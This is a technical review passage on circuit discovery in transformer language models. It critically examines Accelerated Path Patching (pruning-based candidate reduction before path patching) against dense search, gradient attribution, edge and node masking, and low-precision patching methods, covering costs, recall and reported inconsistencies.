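At matched performance, every path patching circuit in GPT-2 small was smaller than the pruned circuits. The smallest gap to Contrastive-FLAP was 4.17%, which matches only the docstring task, where path patching kept 46 heads and Contrastive-FLAP kept 48. On average, Contrastive-FLAP kept more than twice as many heads as path patching.

Part of the reason is that pruning keeps heads in order of rank. Keeping a low-scoring essential head means keeping every head that scores higher, so the lowest-ranked essential head determines the size of the circuit. The 38-head circuit for gendered pronouns contains the five-head reference circuit, which performs almost identically. The other 33 heads are therefore unnecessary at that level of performance, and the larger circuit is not subset-minimal.

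A ranking also scores each head separately, so it does not capture how heads work together. If two heads do the same job and change by the same amount, they get equal scores, even though the circuit may need only one of them. Path patching partly solves this problem because it accepts a head only if it affects the output through a particular receiver.

The circuits in the paper's table illustrate how much a few heads can matter. For these, Andersen and colleagues stopped pruning just before a sharp drop in performance. They selected them for use in combination, so they may not be the best that either method can do alone:

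| Task | Path patching | FLAP | Contrastive-FLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 heads (97%) | 49 heads (94%), 17 shared | 22 heads (67%), 16 shared |
| Greater-than | 8 (80%) | 16 (8%), 3 shared | 31 (69%), 7 shared |
| Gendered pronouns | 5 (75%) | 35 (33%), 3 shared | 29 (32%), 4 shared |
| Induction | 22 (93%) | 9 (49%), 3 shared | 45 (89%), 20 shared |
| Docstring | 46 (65%) | 23 (36%), overlap unclear | 52 (69%), 33 shared |

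The percentages are restored performance, and "shared" means also found in the path patching circuit. The overlap for FLAP on docstring is unclear because the paper reports 36.33% for both recall and performance, and no whole number of heads out of 46 gives that recall.

On IOI, Contrastive-FLAP's circuit is almost the same size as the path patching circuit and shares 16 heads with it, but restores 30 points less. On gendered pronouns, keeping 29 heads restores only 32%, while keeping nine more, including the missing reference head, raises this to 75%.

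The case against pruning alone is weaker in the larger models. For IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, Contrastive-FLAP kept 219 heads and restored 71%, while path patching found 221 heads that restored 73%. Despite these similar results, the two circuits share only 55% of their heads. For docstring in Qwen2.5-0.5B, Contrastive-FLAP restored 72% with 133 heads, while none of the 16 path patching settings restored more than 39%, even with 259 heads.

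Contrastive-FLAP can also do worse than path patching. On gendered pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B, it kept 250 heads and restored 21%, while path patching restored 69% with half as many heads. Ordinary FLAP restored 2% with 195 heads.

In four of the 20 comparisons (four models on five tasks), Contrastive-FLAP kept fewer heads than FLAP with equal or higher recall, while FLAP never did the same against Contrastive-FLAP. In the other 16, the method that kept more heads also found more of the reference circuit, so those results don't show whether its higher recall came from ranking heads better or from keeping more of them.

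## Accelerated Path Patching: procedure, savings and match with the dense search

The two pruning scores keep most of the heads that path patching would find, along with many that it would reject. Accelerated Path Patching (APP) therefore uses them only to shorten the list of candidates. It has four steps:

1. Rank the heads with FLAP on the clean prompts and keep the top of the ranking.
2. Rank them again with Contrastive-FLAP, which compares clean and corrupted prompts, and keep the top of that ranking too.
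3. Merge the two lists, keeping every head that is on either one.
4. Run automatic path patching on the merged list.

Andersen and colleagues merge the lists, which keeps heads that rank highly on only one of the scores. This makes sense because path patching runs after pruning, so it can reject a head that pruning kept needlessly but never tests one that pruning removed.

### From 144 heads to 19

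For IOI in GPT-2 small, the dense search (path patching on the unpruned model) found a circuit of 21 heads. These are the results at each stage of APP:

| Stage | Heads | Heads shared with the dense circuit | Restored performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 144 | 21 | 100% |
| FLAP | 49 | 17 | 94% |
| Contrastive-FLAP | 22 | 16 | 67% |
| Merged list | 54 | 19 | 93% |
| Path patching on the merged list | 19 | 18 | 82% |

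The two pruned lists share 17 heads, 14 of which are in the dense circuit. Keeping only those 17 would have lost seven of the dense circuit's 21 heads before the search began, while merging the lists loses two. Path patching on the merged list then removes 34 of the 35 heads outside the dense circuit and one of the 19 remaining dense-circuit heads. The final circuit restores 82% of the logit difference, compared with 97% for the dense circuit, so the three missing heads seem to matter.

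The paper doesn't make clear whether the pruned heads keep running during step 4. The procedure only restricts path patching to the merged list, which suggests that the pruned heads keep running and the search doesn't test them. But a figure caption describes running path patching on "the remaining sparse model", which suggests that they are switched off. This could change which heads the search finds. If pruning removed a name mover and left it switched off, the backup name movers would take over and the search would probably find them instead. If the name mover kept running, the backups would stay mostly inactive and the search would find neither.

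### Where to stop pruning

A ranking doesn't determine how many heads to keep, so Andersen and colleagues remove heads in order of rank and watch restored performance. A sudden fall, which they call a cliff point, suggests that pruning has just removed a head the task depends on. They stop pruning just before that point.

They require a sparsity of at least 0.6, so each list can contain at most 40% of the heads. Beyond that minimum they consider three cut-offs: just before the first drop, just before the largest drop, and a fixed sparsity of 0.75. Here is an invented example for a model with 144 heads:

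| Sparsity | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads kept | 58 | 50 | 43 | 36 | 29 | 22 |
| Restored performance | 95% | 94% | 80% | 78% | 76% | 30% |

The first drop comes after 0.65 and the largest after 0.80, so the three candidates keep 50, 29 and 36 heads.

Three candidates for each score give nine possible merged lists. Andersen and colleagues evaluate all nine and choose the one with the best trade-off between performance and size. They don't give a formula for this trade-off or define how large a fall counts as a drop, so another researcher following the same procedure could choose a different list. They also don't explain the values 0.6 and 0.75, although they note elsewhere that models often fail badly once pruning removes more than 70% of the model.

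The minimum of 0.6 keeps each list short, but it can force pruning past the point where it starts to remove useful heads. On induction in GPT-2 small, pruning with each score had already removed at least one reference head before the first permitted cut-off, and the merged list contains 20 of the 22 reference heads.

The fixed cut-off has a similar problem. In Qwen2.5-7B, FLAP kept 195 heads on four of the five tasks, almost exactly a quarter of the model's 784, so these lists probably come from the 0.75 cut-off. The heads kept restored only 2% to 36% of the logit difference, so performance had already collapsed.

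Merging two lists of heads can help even when each fails alone. On gendered pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B, neither list restored more than 21%, but the merged list of 317 heads restored 71%, apparently because each list contained needed heads that the other lacked.

These cuts are deeper than the main ones reported in *Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which compared FLAP with other methods after removing 20%, 30% and 50% of Meta's LLaMA models. With FLAP, the smallest model's perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, rose from 12.6 to 14.6 with 20% removed and to 31.8 with 50% removed. FLAP did better than the other methods at every level, but those results include the added constants that APP leaves out.

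### The saving to expect

In the APP paper's tables, merging removes an average of 65% of the heads from the search across the four models and five tasks. The smallest reduction is 56%, for induction in Qwen2.5-0.5B, where 149 of 336 heads remain. The paper's experiments section also gives 56% as the minimum, but its abstract gives it as the average.

The effect on the cost follows from the earlier formula for the number of tests. Suppose pruning leaves a share $f$ of the heads, spread evenly over the layers, and the search on the merged list returns a circuit $C'$. Each receiver in layer $l_r$ then has $fHl_r$ possible senders instead of $Hl_r$, so the number of tests is

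$$T_{\text{APP}} = f\left(LH + H\sum_{r \in C'} l_r\right)$$

If the search accepts the same receivers as before, the number of tests falls by a factor of $1/f$. If the number of receivers also falls to a fraction $f$ of its earlier value, the saving approaches $1/f^2$ as the first round becomes a smaller part of the total.

| Heads remaining | Saving with the same receivers ($1/f$) | Saving if receivers shrink equally ($1/f^2$) |
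|---|---|---|
| 44% (the largest share) | 2.3 times | 5.1 times |
| 35% (the average) | 2.9 times | 8.2 times |
| 26% (the smallest share) | 3.9 times | 15 times |

Andersen and colleagues measured computation in GFLOPs, or billions of arithmetic operations. APP needed 2.45 to 8.33 times fewer operations than the dense search in GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-0.5B, and 4.11 to 14.87 times fewer in GPT-2 large and Qwen2.5-7B. These figures fall within the range in the table, so the two effects together could explain them. Computation time followed a similar pattern.

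The abstract describes the savings as a "speed up" of 59.63% to 93.27%. These percentages are the share of operations saved, so the 93% figure corresponds to the 14.87-fold saving. A process with a 93% speed-up in the usual sense would still take a little over half as long. For IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, the search would take between one and four hours, down from an idealised estimate of 15 hours for a dense search.

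Whether a search saves closer to $1/f$ or $1/f^2$ depends on the thresholds. The two IOI circuits chosen for GPT-2 small have 21 and 19 heads, so the number of receivers barely changes and the estimated saving is 2.9 times. The saving is much larger over the full sweep of 16 threshold settings, where the dense circuits contain 784 heads in total and the APP circuits 308. That is 39% as many, close to the 38% of heads that pruning left. In Qwen2.5-7B, the total falls from 4,775 to 1,830, or 38%, and pruning left 39% of heads. For IOI, at least, the number of receivers over the full sweep fell about as much as the number of candidates.

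The share of heads left after pruning stays roughly constant as models get larger, averaging 34% in GPT-2 small, 37% in Qwen2.5-0.5B, 33% in GPT-2 large and 36% in Qwen2.5-7B. If this held for larger models, APP would reduce the computation by a roughly constant factor without changing how quickly it grows with model size.

### Whether the savings include the cost of pruning

Andersen and colleagues don't say which threshold settings their operation counts cover, or whether the counts include the pruning scores, the search for cliff points or the evaluation of the nine merged lists. The omission matters for a single search in a small model but has little effect elsewhere.

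Scoring takes four passes over sets of 100 prompts. Finding the cliff points takes about 400 passes for a full sparsity sweep with both scores, and the nine merged lists take another 18. The total is about 430 passes, or fewer than 200 if the sweep starts at the minimum sparsity of 0.6.

The next table adds this to the estimated compute for the IOI search in GPT-2 small. All the figures are calculated, assuming that circuit heads are spread evenly over the layers and that the program caches only the clean and corrupted runs.

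| | Dense search | APP without pruning cost | APP with pruning cost | Saving without and with pruning cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search, chosen circuits | 2,900 passes | 1,000 | 1,400 | 2.9 and 2.0 times |
| All 16 threshold settings | 105,800 | 16,100 | 16,600 | 6.6 and 6.4 times |

The researcher prunes only once, however many thresholds they try afterwards. Pruning a larger model takes about the same number of passes, while path patching takes many more. For the chosen IOI circuits in GPT-2 large, the same estimate gives 135,800 passes for the dense search and 19,900 for APP, so another 430 for pruning would make almost no difference.

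### How closely the circuits match

For each task and model, Andersen and colleagues compared one APP circuit with one dense circuit. The percentages after the circuit sizes are restored performance, and recall and precision are measured against the dense circuit.

| Model and task | Merged list | Dense circuit | APP circuit | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2 small** | | | | | |
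| IOI | 54 heads | 21 heads (97%) | 19 heads (82%) | 86% | 95% |
| Greater-than | 37 | 8 (80%) | 18 (77%) | 88% | 39% |
| Gendered pronouns | 48 | 5 (75%) | 5 (75%) | 80% | 80% |
| Induction | 47 | 22 (93%) | 16 (90%) | 68% | 93% |
| Docstring | 60 | 36 (60%) | 26 (56%) | 67% | 92% |
| **GPT-2 large** | | | | | |
| IOI | 220 | 193 (93%) | 92 (68%) | 48% | 100% |
| Greater-than | 237 | 27 (76%) | 23 (77%) | 78% | 91% |
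| Gendered pronouns | 310 | 73 (74%) | 23 (80%) | 34% | 100% |
| Induction | 186 | 67 (91%) | 87 (84%) | 58% | 45% |
| Docstring | 221 | 95 (68%) | 50 (54%) | 51% | 98% |
| **Qwen2.5-0.5B** | | | | | |
| IOI | 114 | 62 (76%) | 36 (76%) | 56% | 97% |
| Greater-than | 138 | 20 (75%) | 28 (75%) | 80% | 57% |
| Gendered pronouns | 89 | 25 (87%) | 33 (61%) | 44% | 33% |
| Induction | 149 | 18 (76%) | 21 (84%) | 83% | 71% |
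| Docstring | 133 | 34 (36%) | 32 (37%) | 65% | 69% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | | | | | |
| IOI | 303 | 121 (61%) | 137 (62%) | 74% | 54% |
| Greater-than | 232 | 34 (79%) | 62 (79%) | 68% | 37% |
| Gendered pronouns | 317 | 125 (69%) | 126 (77%) | 48% | 48% |
| Induction | 206 | 10 (68%) | 6 (65%) | 40% | 67% |
| Docstring | 336 | 101 (59%) | 79 (49%) | 60% | 72% |

Averaged over the paper's task means, APP's recall is about 64% and its precision about 72%, so it misses more than a third of the dense circuit. Recall averages 78% in GPT-2 small, 66% in Qwen2.5-0.5B, 58% in Qwen2.5-7B and 54% in GPT-2 large. The abstract's description of "substantial overlap" is therefore fair for GPT-2 small but generous for the other models. Recall is lowest in the two largest models, where a faster search would be most useful.

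The two methods are closer in performance, with Andersen and colleagues reporting a mean restored performance of 70.42% for APP and 76.00% for the dense search. Five cases account for the whole difference, with APP restoring at least 10 percentage points less in each: IOI and docstring in GPT-2 large, IOI in GPT-2 small, gendered pronouns in Qwen2.5-0.5B and docstring in Qwen2.5-7B. In the other 15 cases, the two methods are nearly equal on average, and APP is ahead in seven.

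APP's circuit is smaller in 11 cases, larger in eight and the same size in one. Most of the larger circuits are in the Qwen models. On greater-than, APP returns a larger circuit in every model except GPT-2 large.

### Cases where the searches differ

On gendered pronouns in GPT-2 large, APP's 23 heads restore 80% of performance, while the dense search's 73 restore 74%. All of APP's heads are in the dense circuit, so the dense circuit isn't subset-minimal at its own level of performance. APP's low recall of 34% counts against it here, although its circuit is better by both measures the researchers used to choose circuits.

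The difference in size came mainly from the path patching that followed pruning. The merged list still contained 60 of the 73 dense heads, and path patching rejected most of them. The dense search might not have found the same small circuit with a stricter threshold. One of its settings also returned 23 heads for this task, but they restored only 5%.

APP does much worse on IOI in the same model. Its 92 heads are again all in the dense circuit, but they restore 68% of performance, compared with 93% for the full 193. Pruning removed 90 of the 101 missing heads before path patching began. The merged list of 220 heads still restored 87%, so most of the performance was lost during path patching.

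The Greater-than task in GPT-2 small shows how the 75% rule can increase the size of a circuit. Pruning removed one of the eight heads found by the dense search. With some thresholds, APP then found eight-head circuits that restored 68–69% of performance. To get above 75%, Andersen and colleagues had to accept 18 heads, which included the other seven dense-search heads but lowered precision to 39%.

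APP failed most clearly on gendered pronouns in Qwen2.5-0.5B, where its circuit was larger than the dense circuit but restored 26 percentage points less and contained only 11 of the dense circuit's 25 heads. None of the 16 APP settings restored more than 63% on this task. The merged list restored 70%, compared with 87% for the dense circuit, which suggests that pruning had already removed something important.

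APP and the dense search can find circuits that are similar in size and performance but contain different heads. In Qwen2.5-7B, their circuits for the gendered pronouns task have 125 and 126 heads but share only 60. APP's circuit restores 77% of performance and the dense circuit 69%.

Across all 20 cases, the merged lists restored 84% on average, more than the dense circuits did, but the merged lists are usually much larger. Pruning generally left enough heads to do the task, even when it removed some that the dense search had chosen.

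### Entries that disagree

Several figures in the paper conflict. For IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, the paper compares APP with the 121-head dense circuit but compares pruning with the 221-head one. This matters because APP's 62% is about equal to the smaller circuit's performance but 11 points below the larger one's. Neither circuit fits the researchers' stated rule, which is to use the smallest dense circuit above 75%. That circuit has 442 heads and restores 85%.

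The recall and precision for this case are also inconsistent. A recall of 74.38% matches 90 of 121 heads, so if APP's circuit has 137 heads, its precision should be 66%, not the reported 53.57%. The recall cannot have been measured against the 221-head circuit either, because 137 heads could cover at most 62% of it.

The averages mix the two sets of dense circuits. The dense search's mean of 76.00% uses the 221-head IOI circuit and a different set of docstring circuits from those listed beside APP's. Averaging the listed dense circuits instead gives 74.60%, which reduces APP's deficit from 5.6 points to 4.2.

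Other inconsistencies are smaller. For gendered pronouns in GPT-2 large, a recall of 34.24% with perfect precision implies 25 heads, but the table lists 23. For docstring in Qwen2.5-7B, the listed size and recall imply a precision of 77%, not 72%. Correcting the two precision figures for Qwen2.5-7B would raise the overall average by less than one point, so these errors affect individual cases more than the general result.

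### Why a pruned head cannot return

During path patching, APP chooses every sender and receiver from the merged list. No later step adds heads to that list, so the final circuit's recall cannot exceed the list's recall. Andersen and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Van Breda and Acar found a milder form of the problem in their greedy search, where early deletions led to circuits that were larger than necessary. Their search tested each component before deleting it, while APP removes most of the model on the basis of two scores.

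Pruning one head can also make the search miss others. The search works backwards, so it finds many early heads only through the later heads they influence. In the IOI circuit, the duplicate token and induction heads act mainly through the S-inhibition heads. If pruning removed all the S-inhibition heads, the search would never test those connections. It could still find the earlier heads through another receiver, but their direct effect on the logits might be too small to pass the thresholds.

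Pruning may also change the thresholds. A head passes if its effect is at least $K$ standard deviations above the average, with a small adjustment for early layers. Suppose ten of GPT-2 small's 144 heads each lower the logit difference by 0.5 and the others have no effect. With $K = 2.5$, and ignoring the adjustment, a head needs an effect of about 0.35 to pass, so all ten do. Now suppose pruning keeps those ten and 44 of the others. The mean and standard deviation both rise because there are fewer zeros, and a head now needs an effect of about 0.58. None of the ten passes, even though pruning removed only heads with no effect.

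This happens only if the program calculates the mean and standard deviation over the remaining heads, which the paper doesn't specify. It would help explain why APP returned fewer heads than the dense search at every setting for IOI in GPT-2 small. In this table, the first number in each pair is for the dense search and the second is for APP:

| Floor $\epsilon$ | $K = 1$ | $K = 1.5$ | $K = 2$ | $K = 2.5$ |
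|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 115 and 44 heads (114% and 92%) | 112 and 31 (112% and 92%) | 46 and 19 (111% and 67%) | 27 and 15 (106% and 54%) |
| 0.002 | 115 and 28 (114% and 84%) | 112 and 24 (112% and 79%) | 46 and 19 (111% and 67%) | 27 and 15 (106% and 54%) |
| 0.01 | 34 and 19 (113% and 82%) | 31 and 16 (110% and 68%) | 25 and 16 (105% and 69%) | 21 and 15 (97% and 65%) |
| 0.02 | 23 and 13 (94% and 27%) | 19 and 12 (53% and 25%) | 18 and 12 (41% and 25%) | 13 and 10 (27% and 9%) |

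The dense search finds its 21-head circuit with $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $K = 2.5$. With the same thresholds, APP finds 15 heads that restore 65%. Lowering $K$ to 1 produces the 19-head circuit. Researchers using APP should therefore choose new thresholds rather than reuse those that worked for a dense search. Andersen and colleagues suggest that a wider sweep with APP alone could find better circuits, and such a sweep is more practical because APP needs less compute.

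### Missing controls and other limits

The paper doesn't report what would happen if the first stage removed heads at random, but the sizes of the lists give part of the answer. Based on the paper's table, the merged lists contain about 78% of the dense circuits' heads on average. Random lists of the same sizes would contain about 35%, so the pruning scores clearly do better than chance at keeping the heads that path patching would choose. The paper's text gives somewhat different averages for each model, but they lead to the same conclusion.

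Restored performance has to be measured by experiment, because different heads may be able to do the same job. A researcher could draw several random lists of 54 heads from GPT-2 small, run path patching on each, and compare the resulting circuits with APP's. The comparison would also show how much of the final performance comes from path patching and how much from the pruning scores.

Other studies include random controls. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) used path patching to find 38 heads, out of 672, that recover most of a model's ability on a task that requires tracking changing information. It compared this candidate circuit with ten random sets of 38 heads.

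*Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) compared random pruning of GPT-2 small's heads with pruning by the size of their query weights. Removing the 30% of heads with the smallest weights removed 10 of the 26 heads in the published IOI circuit. Random pruning would remove about eight on average, so pruning by weight size preserved the circuit no better than chance. The model still did better on IOI than after random pruning, with an average logit difference of 0.20 compared with −0.71. The unpruned model scored 2.94, so both pruned versions had lost nearly all of their ability. The study used one random selection at each level of sparsity and set the removed heads to zero, which makes its performance figures hard to compare with APP's. But it shows that pruning by a score can leave a model performing better than random pruning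 does without preserving more of a known circuit.

APP also searches only attention heads. FLAP can score MLP components too, and Andersen and colleagues suggest adding them for tasks that rely heavily on MLPs, such as recalling facts. When Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed 30% of GPT-2 small's MLP neurons, chosen by weight size, and left all 26 IOI heads in place, the share of prompts on which the model chose the correct name fell from 94.8% to 17.7%. Name mover 9.6 gave 65% of its attention to the repeated name and 5% to the correct one, because the heads no longer received the information they rely on. APP leaves the MLPs intact, so it doesn't cause this failure, but its circuits don't identify which MLP computations the heads depend on.

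The evidence for APP comes from one preprint that covers five short tasks, four models and 16 threshold settings, with a single result for each combination. The choice of prompts could therefore explain some of the smaller differences between APP and the dense search, including several of the cases where APP leads by about a point or less.

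## Other ways to make the search cheaper

APP runs fewer path patching tests, but each test takes as much compute as before. Other methods estimate the results from gradients, train a mask that selects the circuit, or run each test at lower numerical precision. Some take minutes where activation patching takes hours, so it is unclear whether a pruning score like Contrastive-FLAP is the best way to narrow the search.

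### Estimating patches from gradients

Attribution patching estimates what activation patching would measure without running the patched model. Neel Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, derived it by treating a patch as a small change to one activation. Let $L(a)$ be the logit difference on the clean prompt when a head's output is $a$. Activation patching measures $L(a_{\text{corr}}) - L(a_{\text{clean}})$. If $L$ is close to a straight line between those two values, then

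$$L(a_{\text{corr}}) - L(a_{\text{clean}}) \approx (a_{\text{corr}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \nabla L(a_{\text{clean}})$$

An indirect effect is the product of the change in a head and the output's sensitivity to that head. One forward pass on each of the two prompts gives the activations, and one backward pass gives the gradients for every activation in the model, so three passes score all the heads at once. A backward pass takes about twice the computation of a forward pass, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes. Nanda estimates that patching every head separately at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL would take about 30,000 times as much computation.

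In the earlier example with heads A, B and C, the activations change by −2, −4 and 0, and the gradients are 0.6, 0 and 3. Multiplying each change by its gradient gives −1.2, 0 and 0, which equal the effects of patching because that model is linear.

Nanda takes the gradient on the corrupted prompt, which estimates the effect of denoising instead of noising. In a nonlinear model, the two estimates can give different scores.

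Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended the method from components to connections and called it edge attribution patching (EAP). A receiver's input is the sum of what earlier components wrote, so corrupting one edge changes that input by exactly the change in the sender's output. With $a_s$ as the sender's output and $x_r$ as the receiver's input, the score of an edge is

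$$\left(a_s^{\text{corr}} - a_s^{\text{clean}}\right) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_r}$$

EAP computes one difference for each sender and one gradient for each receiver. After the three passes, scoring all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small takes only multiplication and addition. EAP then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores, and the researcher chooses how many to keep.

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC, which patches edges one at a time, on the IOI, greater-than and docstring tasks. EAP was better than ACDC at separating the published circuits' edges from the rest on two of the three tasks.

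### Where the estimate fails

EAP succeeds even though its estimates are inaccurate. On the docstring task, Syed and colleagues patched the edges of a small model one by one and compared the measured effects with the EAP scores. The scores explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large as those effects. When they gradually moved the worst-estimated edge from its clean to its corrupted value, the logit difference rose quickly at first and then levelled off, so the gradient at the starting point exaggerated the total change.

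A ranking can still be useful when its scores are wrong, if the important edges rank near the top. For IOI, only six edges outside the published circuit had scores beyond ±0.25.

Missing an important edge is a more serious error. It can happen when a component is saturated, so small changes to its input hardly affect its output. Attention is prone to this. Once a head gives nearly all its weight to one word, a slight change in the query barely changes its output, but a large change can move the attention elsewhere.

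Suppose an activation $x$ affects the logit difference through $4/(1+e^{-x})$, and the corruption changes $x$ from 6 to −6. The curve is nearly flat at both ends, so a gradient from either prompt misses almost the whole effect:

| Method | Values of $x$ where it takes the gradient | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 6 | −0.12 |
| Integrated gradients, five points | 4.8, 2.4, 0, −2.4, −4.8 | −4.02 |
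| Activation patching | None | −3.98 |

The middle row shows the fix used in EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced in 2024. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted states. In the original version, these points lie between the two prompts' input embeddings, while the example moves the activation directly. Each point needs its own gradient, so using more points takes more computation.

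Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, tests this repair on four tasks and eight models. At comparable accuracy, circuits from plain EAP had on average 2.3 times as many edges as those from EAP-IG, and circuits from a random ranking had about 13 times as many. The points that EAP-IG averages over can also lie in flat regions, and a later variant, EAP-GP, was designed to avoid this. In the same test, however, EAP-GP's circuits were about 30% larger than EAP-IG's.

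AtP*, a 2024 method from Google DeepMind, addresses two causes of missed components. The first is error from saturated attention. AtP* removes this error by recalculating the attention weights exactly when it estimates the effect of patching a query or key, and using the gradient only for what follows. The second cause is a head whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, so that a small error in either one can hide the head. AtP* handles this with extra backward passes, each blocking the gradient through one layer.

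Gradient methods also restrict the choice of metric. ACDC's usual metric, KL divergence, is at its minimum of zero on an unaltered clean run, so its gradient is also zero and every edge would score zero. Syed and colleagues therefore used task metrics such as the logit difference.

### Training a mask over the edges

EAP scores each edge as if all the others stayed intact, so it can miss edges that matter only in combination. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, avoid this by choosing all the edges together. Their method, Edge Pruning, leaves the model's weights alone and gives each edge from component $j$ to component $i$ a trainable mask $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1. The input to component $i$ becomes

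$$x_i = \sum_{j<i} \left[ z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j \right]$$

where $y_j$ is component $j$'s output in the circuit and $\tilde{y}_j$ is its output on the corrupted prompt. A mask of 1 keeps the edge and a mask of 0 corrupts it. Gradient descent adjusts the masks to keep the circuit's predictions close to the full model's while a penalty pushes the circuit towards a target sparsity. At the end, a threshold such as 0.5 turns every mask into a yes or a no.

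This last step could damage the circuit if many masks were still far from 0 and 1. Edge Pruning therefore adds random noise to each mask during training, stretches its range to between −0.1 and 1.1, and sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1, so many masks land exactly on 0 or 1. Bhaskar and colleagues also found that it was hard to reach high sparsity with edge masks alone, so they added a mask for each component that can remove all of its outgoing edges at once.

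Edge Pruning found circuits in GPT-2 small for a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates. These circuits had 2.65 times fewer edges than those from the next-best method at the same faithfulness. Bhaskar and colleagues also applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million edges. They searched for one circuit for prompts that explain a logic task in words and another for prompts that give worked examples. Each circuit matched the full model with about 0.04% of its edges, or roughly 1,500, and the larger circuit contained 62.7% of the smaller one's edges.

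The main drawback of edge masks is their memory use. Each component receives its own mixture of earlier outputs instead of a shared residual stream, so the program has to store all of those outputs separately.

### Masks on components instead of edges

*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) saves memory by putting masks on components rather than on the edges between them. It masks whole attention and MLP blocks, single heads, and single neurons at the same time. If a block's mask ends at zero, everything inside the block is removed. GPT-2 small needs 55,465 masks. The number of masks grows in proportion to the number of components, while masking every edge between neurons would require a number that grows with the square of that number.

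They measured these times and peak memory requirements:

| Method | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Node pruning | 350 seconds | 6.3 GB |
| EAP | 21 seconds | 72.8 GB |
| Edge Pruning | 2,756 seconds | 33.4 GB |
| DiscoGP (masks on edges and individual weights) | 2,926 seconds | 17.6 GB |

Haider and colleagues summarise this as 3 to 11 times less memory. The 11-fold figure comes from comparing against EAP, which they ran with the whole dataset in a single batch. EAP averages its scores over prompts, so it can also run in smaller batches and use much less memory. The fivefold saving over Edge Pruning is more informative, because Edge Pruning has to store the separate outputs whatever the batch size.

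Node pruning also finds smaller circuits. For IOI in GPT-2 small, its circuit kept 34 of the 144 heads, while Edge Pruning's used 82. But the node-pruned circuit's predictions were further from the full model's, with a KL divergence of 0.47 compared with 0.17 for Edge Pruning. Part of the difference may come from node pruning's training objective, which rewards a large gap between the right and wrong answers as well as similarity to the full model.

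On the greater-than task, node pruning kept nine heads, close to the eight that Andersen and colleagues' dense search found, and removed half of the MLP blocks. Haider and colleagues list as a limitation that it doesn't recover the connections between components, but APP also returns only a list of heads. Node pruning ran on Llama-3.1-8B with a single 40 GB GPU, so it is a direct alternative to APP for models of the size APP was meant to handle.

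### Attribution followed by Edge Pruning

*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) combines EAP and Edge Pruning, much as APP combines pruning and path patching. The framework (HAP) scores all the edges with EAP, removes those with very low scores, and trains Edge Pruning masks on the rest. It also uses the scores to set the masks' starting values.

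The results are for IOI in GPT-2 small, with each method removing about 94% of the edges:

| Method | Logit difference | KL divergence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.13 | Not reported | 4 seconds |
| Edge Pruning | 3.48 | 0.190 | 2,921 seconds |
| HAP | 3.42 | 0.188 | 1,579 seconds |

HAP takes 46% less time than Edge Pruning and finds a circuit that is about as faithful. The reduction is smaller than APP's, probably because Edge Pruning already trains all its masks in parallel. Removing half the edges halves the number of tests for each receiver in path patching, but it doesn't halve the work in an Edge Pruning training step.

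At this sparsity, EAP alone did not recover all four S-inhibition heads, while HAP kept them all. Gu and colleagues attribute this to cooperation between the heads, which get low scores when EAP scores each one separately. Saturation could also contribute, because these heads act by changing where the name movers attend. In either case, HAP kept the heads because it used EAP only for a lenient first cut and Edge Pruning for the difficult choices.

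APP's first stage is stricter, since each of its two lists leaves out at least 60% of the heads. HAP's score estimates the effect on the answer, which APP's scores don't. HAP also scores each connection separately, so it can drop one of a head's connections and keep the others, while APP has to keep or drop the whole head.

The two may also differ in whether a mistake is permanent. APP never tests a head that pruning removed. Gu and colleagues say that low-scoring edges are masked before training, but they also say that the scores serve as initial mask values, which gradient descent could later change. If only the second description applies, Edge Pruning could restore an edge that EAP had scored too low.

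The evidence for HAP is more limited than the evidence for APP. It covers one task in one model, and the researchers had not tuned the threshold for the first cut.

### Running each patch at lower precision

*PAHQ* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025; a different group from Wang and colleagues of the IOI study) keeps every test in ACDC but reduces the compute each one needs. Models usually store numbers with 16 or 32 bits, and arithmetic with 8 bits is faster and takes less memory. However, running all of ACDC at 8 bits leaves it barely able to find circuits. On IOI, its score for separating the published circuit's edges from the rest fell from 0.97 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance.

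One reason is that the 8-bit format rounds coarsely. Between 8 and 16, it can represent only whole numbers. If a sum is 8 and a patch raises one of its terms by 0.4, the result rounds back to 8 and the patch seems to have no effect. Small effects on the model's output can disappear in the same way.

PAHQ (Per Attention Head Quantization) keeps the head under test at 32 bits and runs the other heads at 8 bits. This works because the test depends mainly on the difference that one head makes. For IOI in GPT-2 small, PAHQ cut ACDC's running time from 99 minutes to 21 and its memory use from 6.2 GB to 4.2 GB, while the score fell only from 0.97 to 0.94.

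Most of the saving in time depends on how the program moves data. The high-precision weights are stored in main memory, and the program must copy them to the GPU whenever it tests a new head. When it waited for each copy to finish, the search took 94 minutes, barely less than ordinary ACDC. The time fell to about 20 minutes when the program copied the weights during the 8-bit computation.

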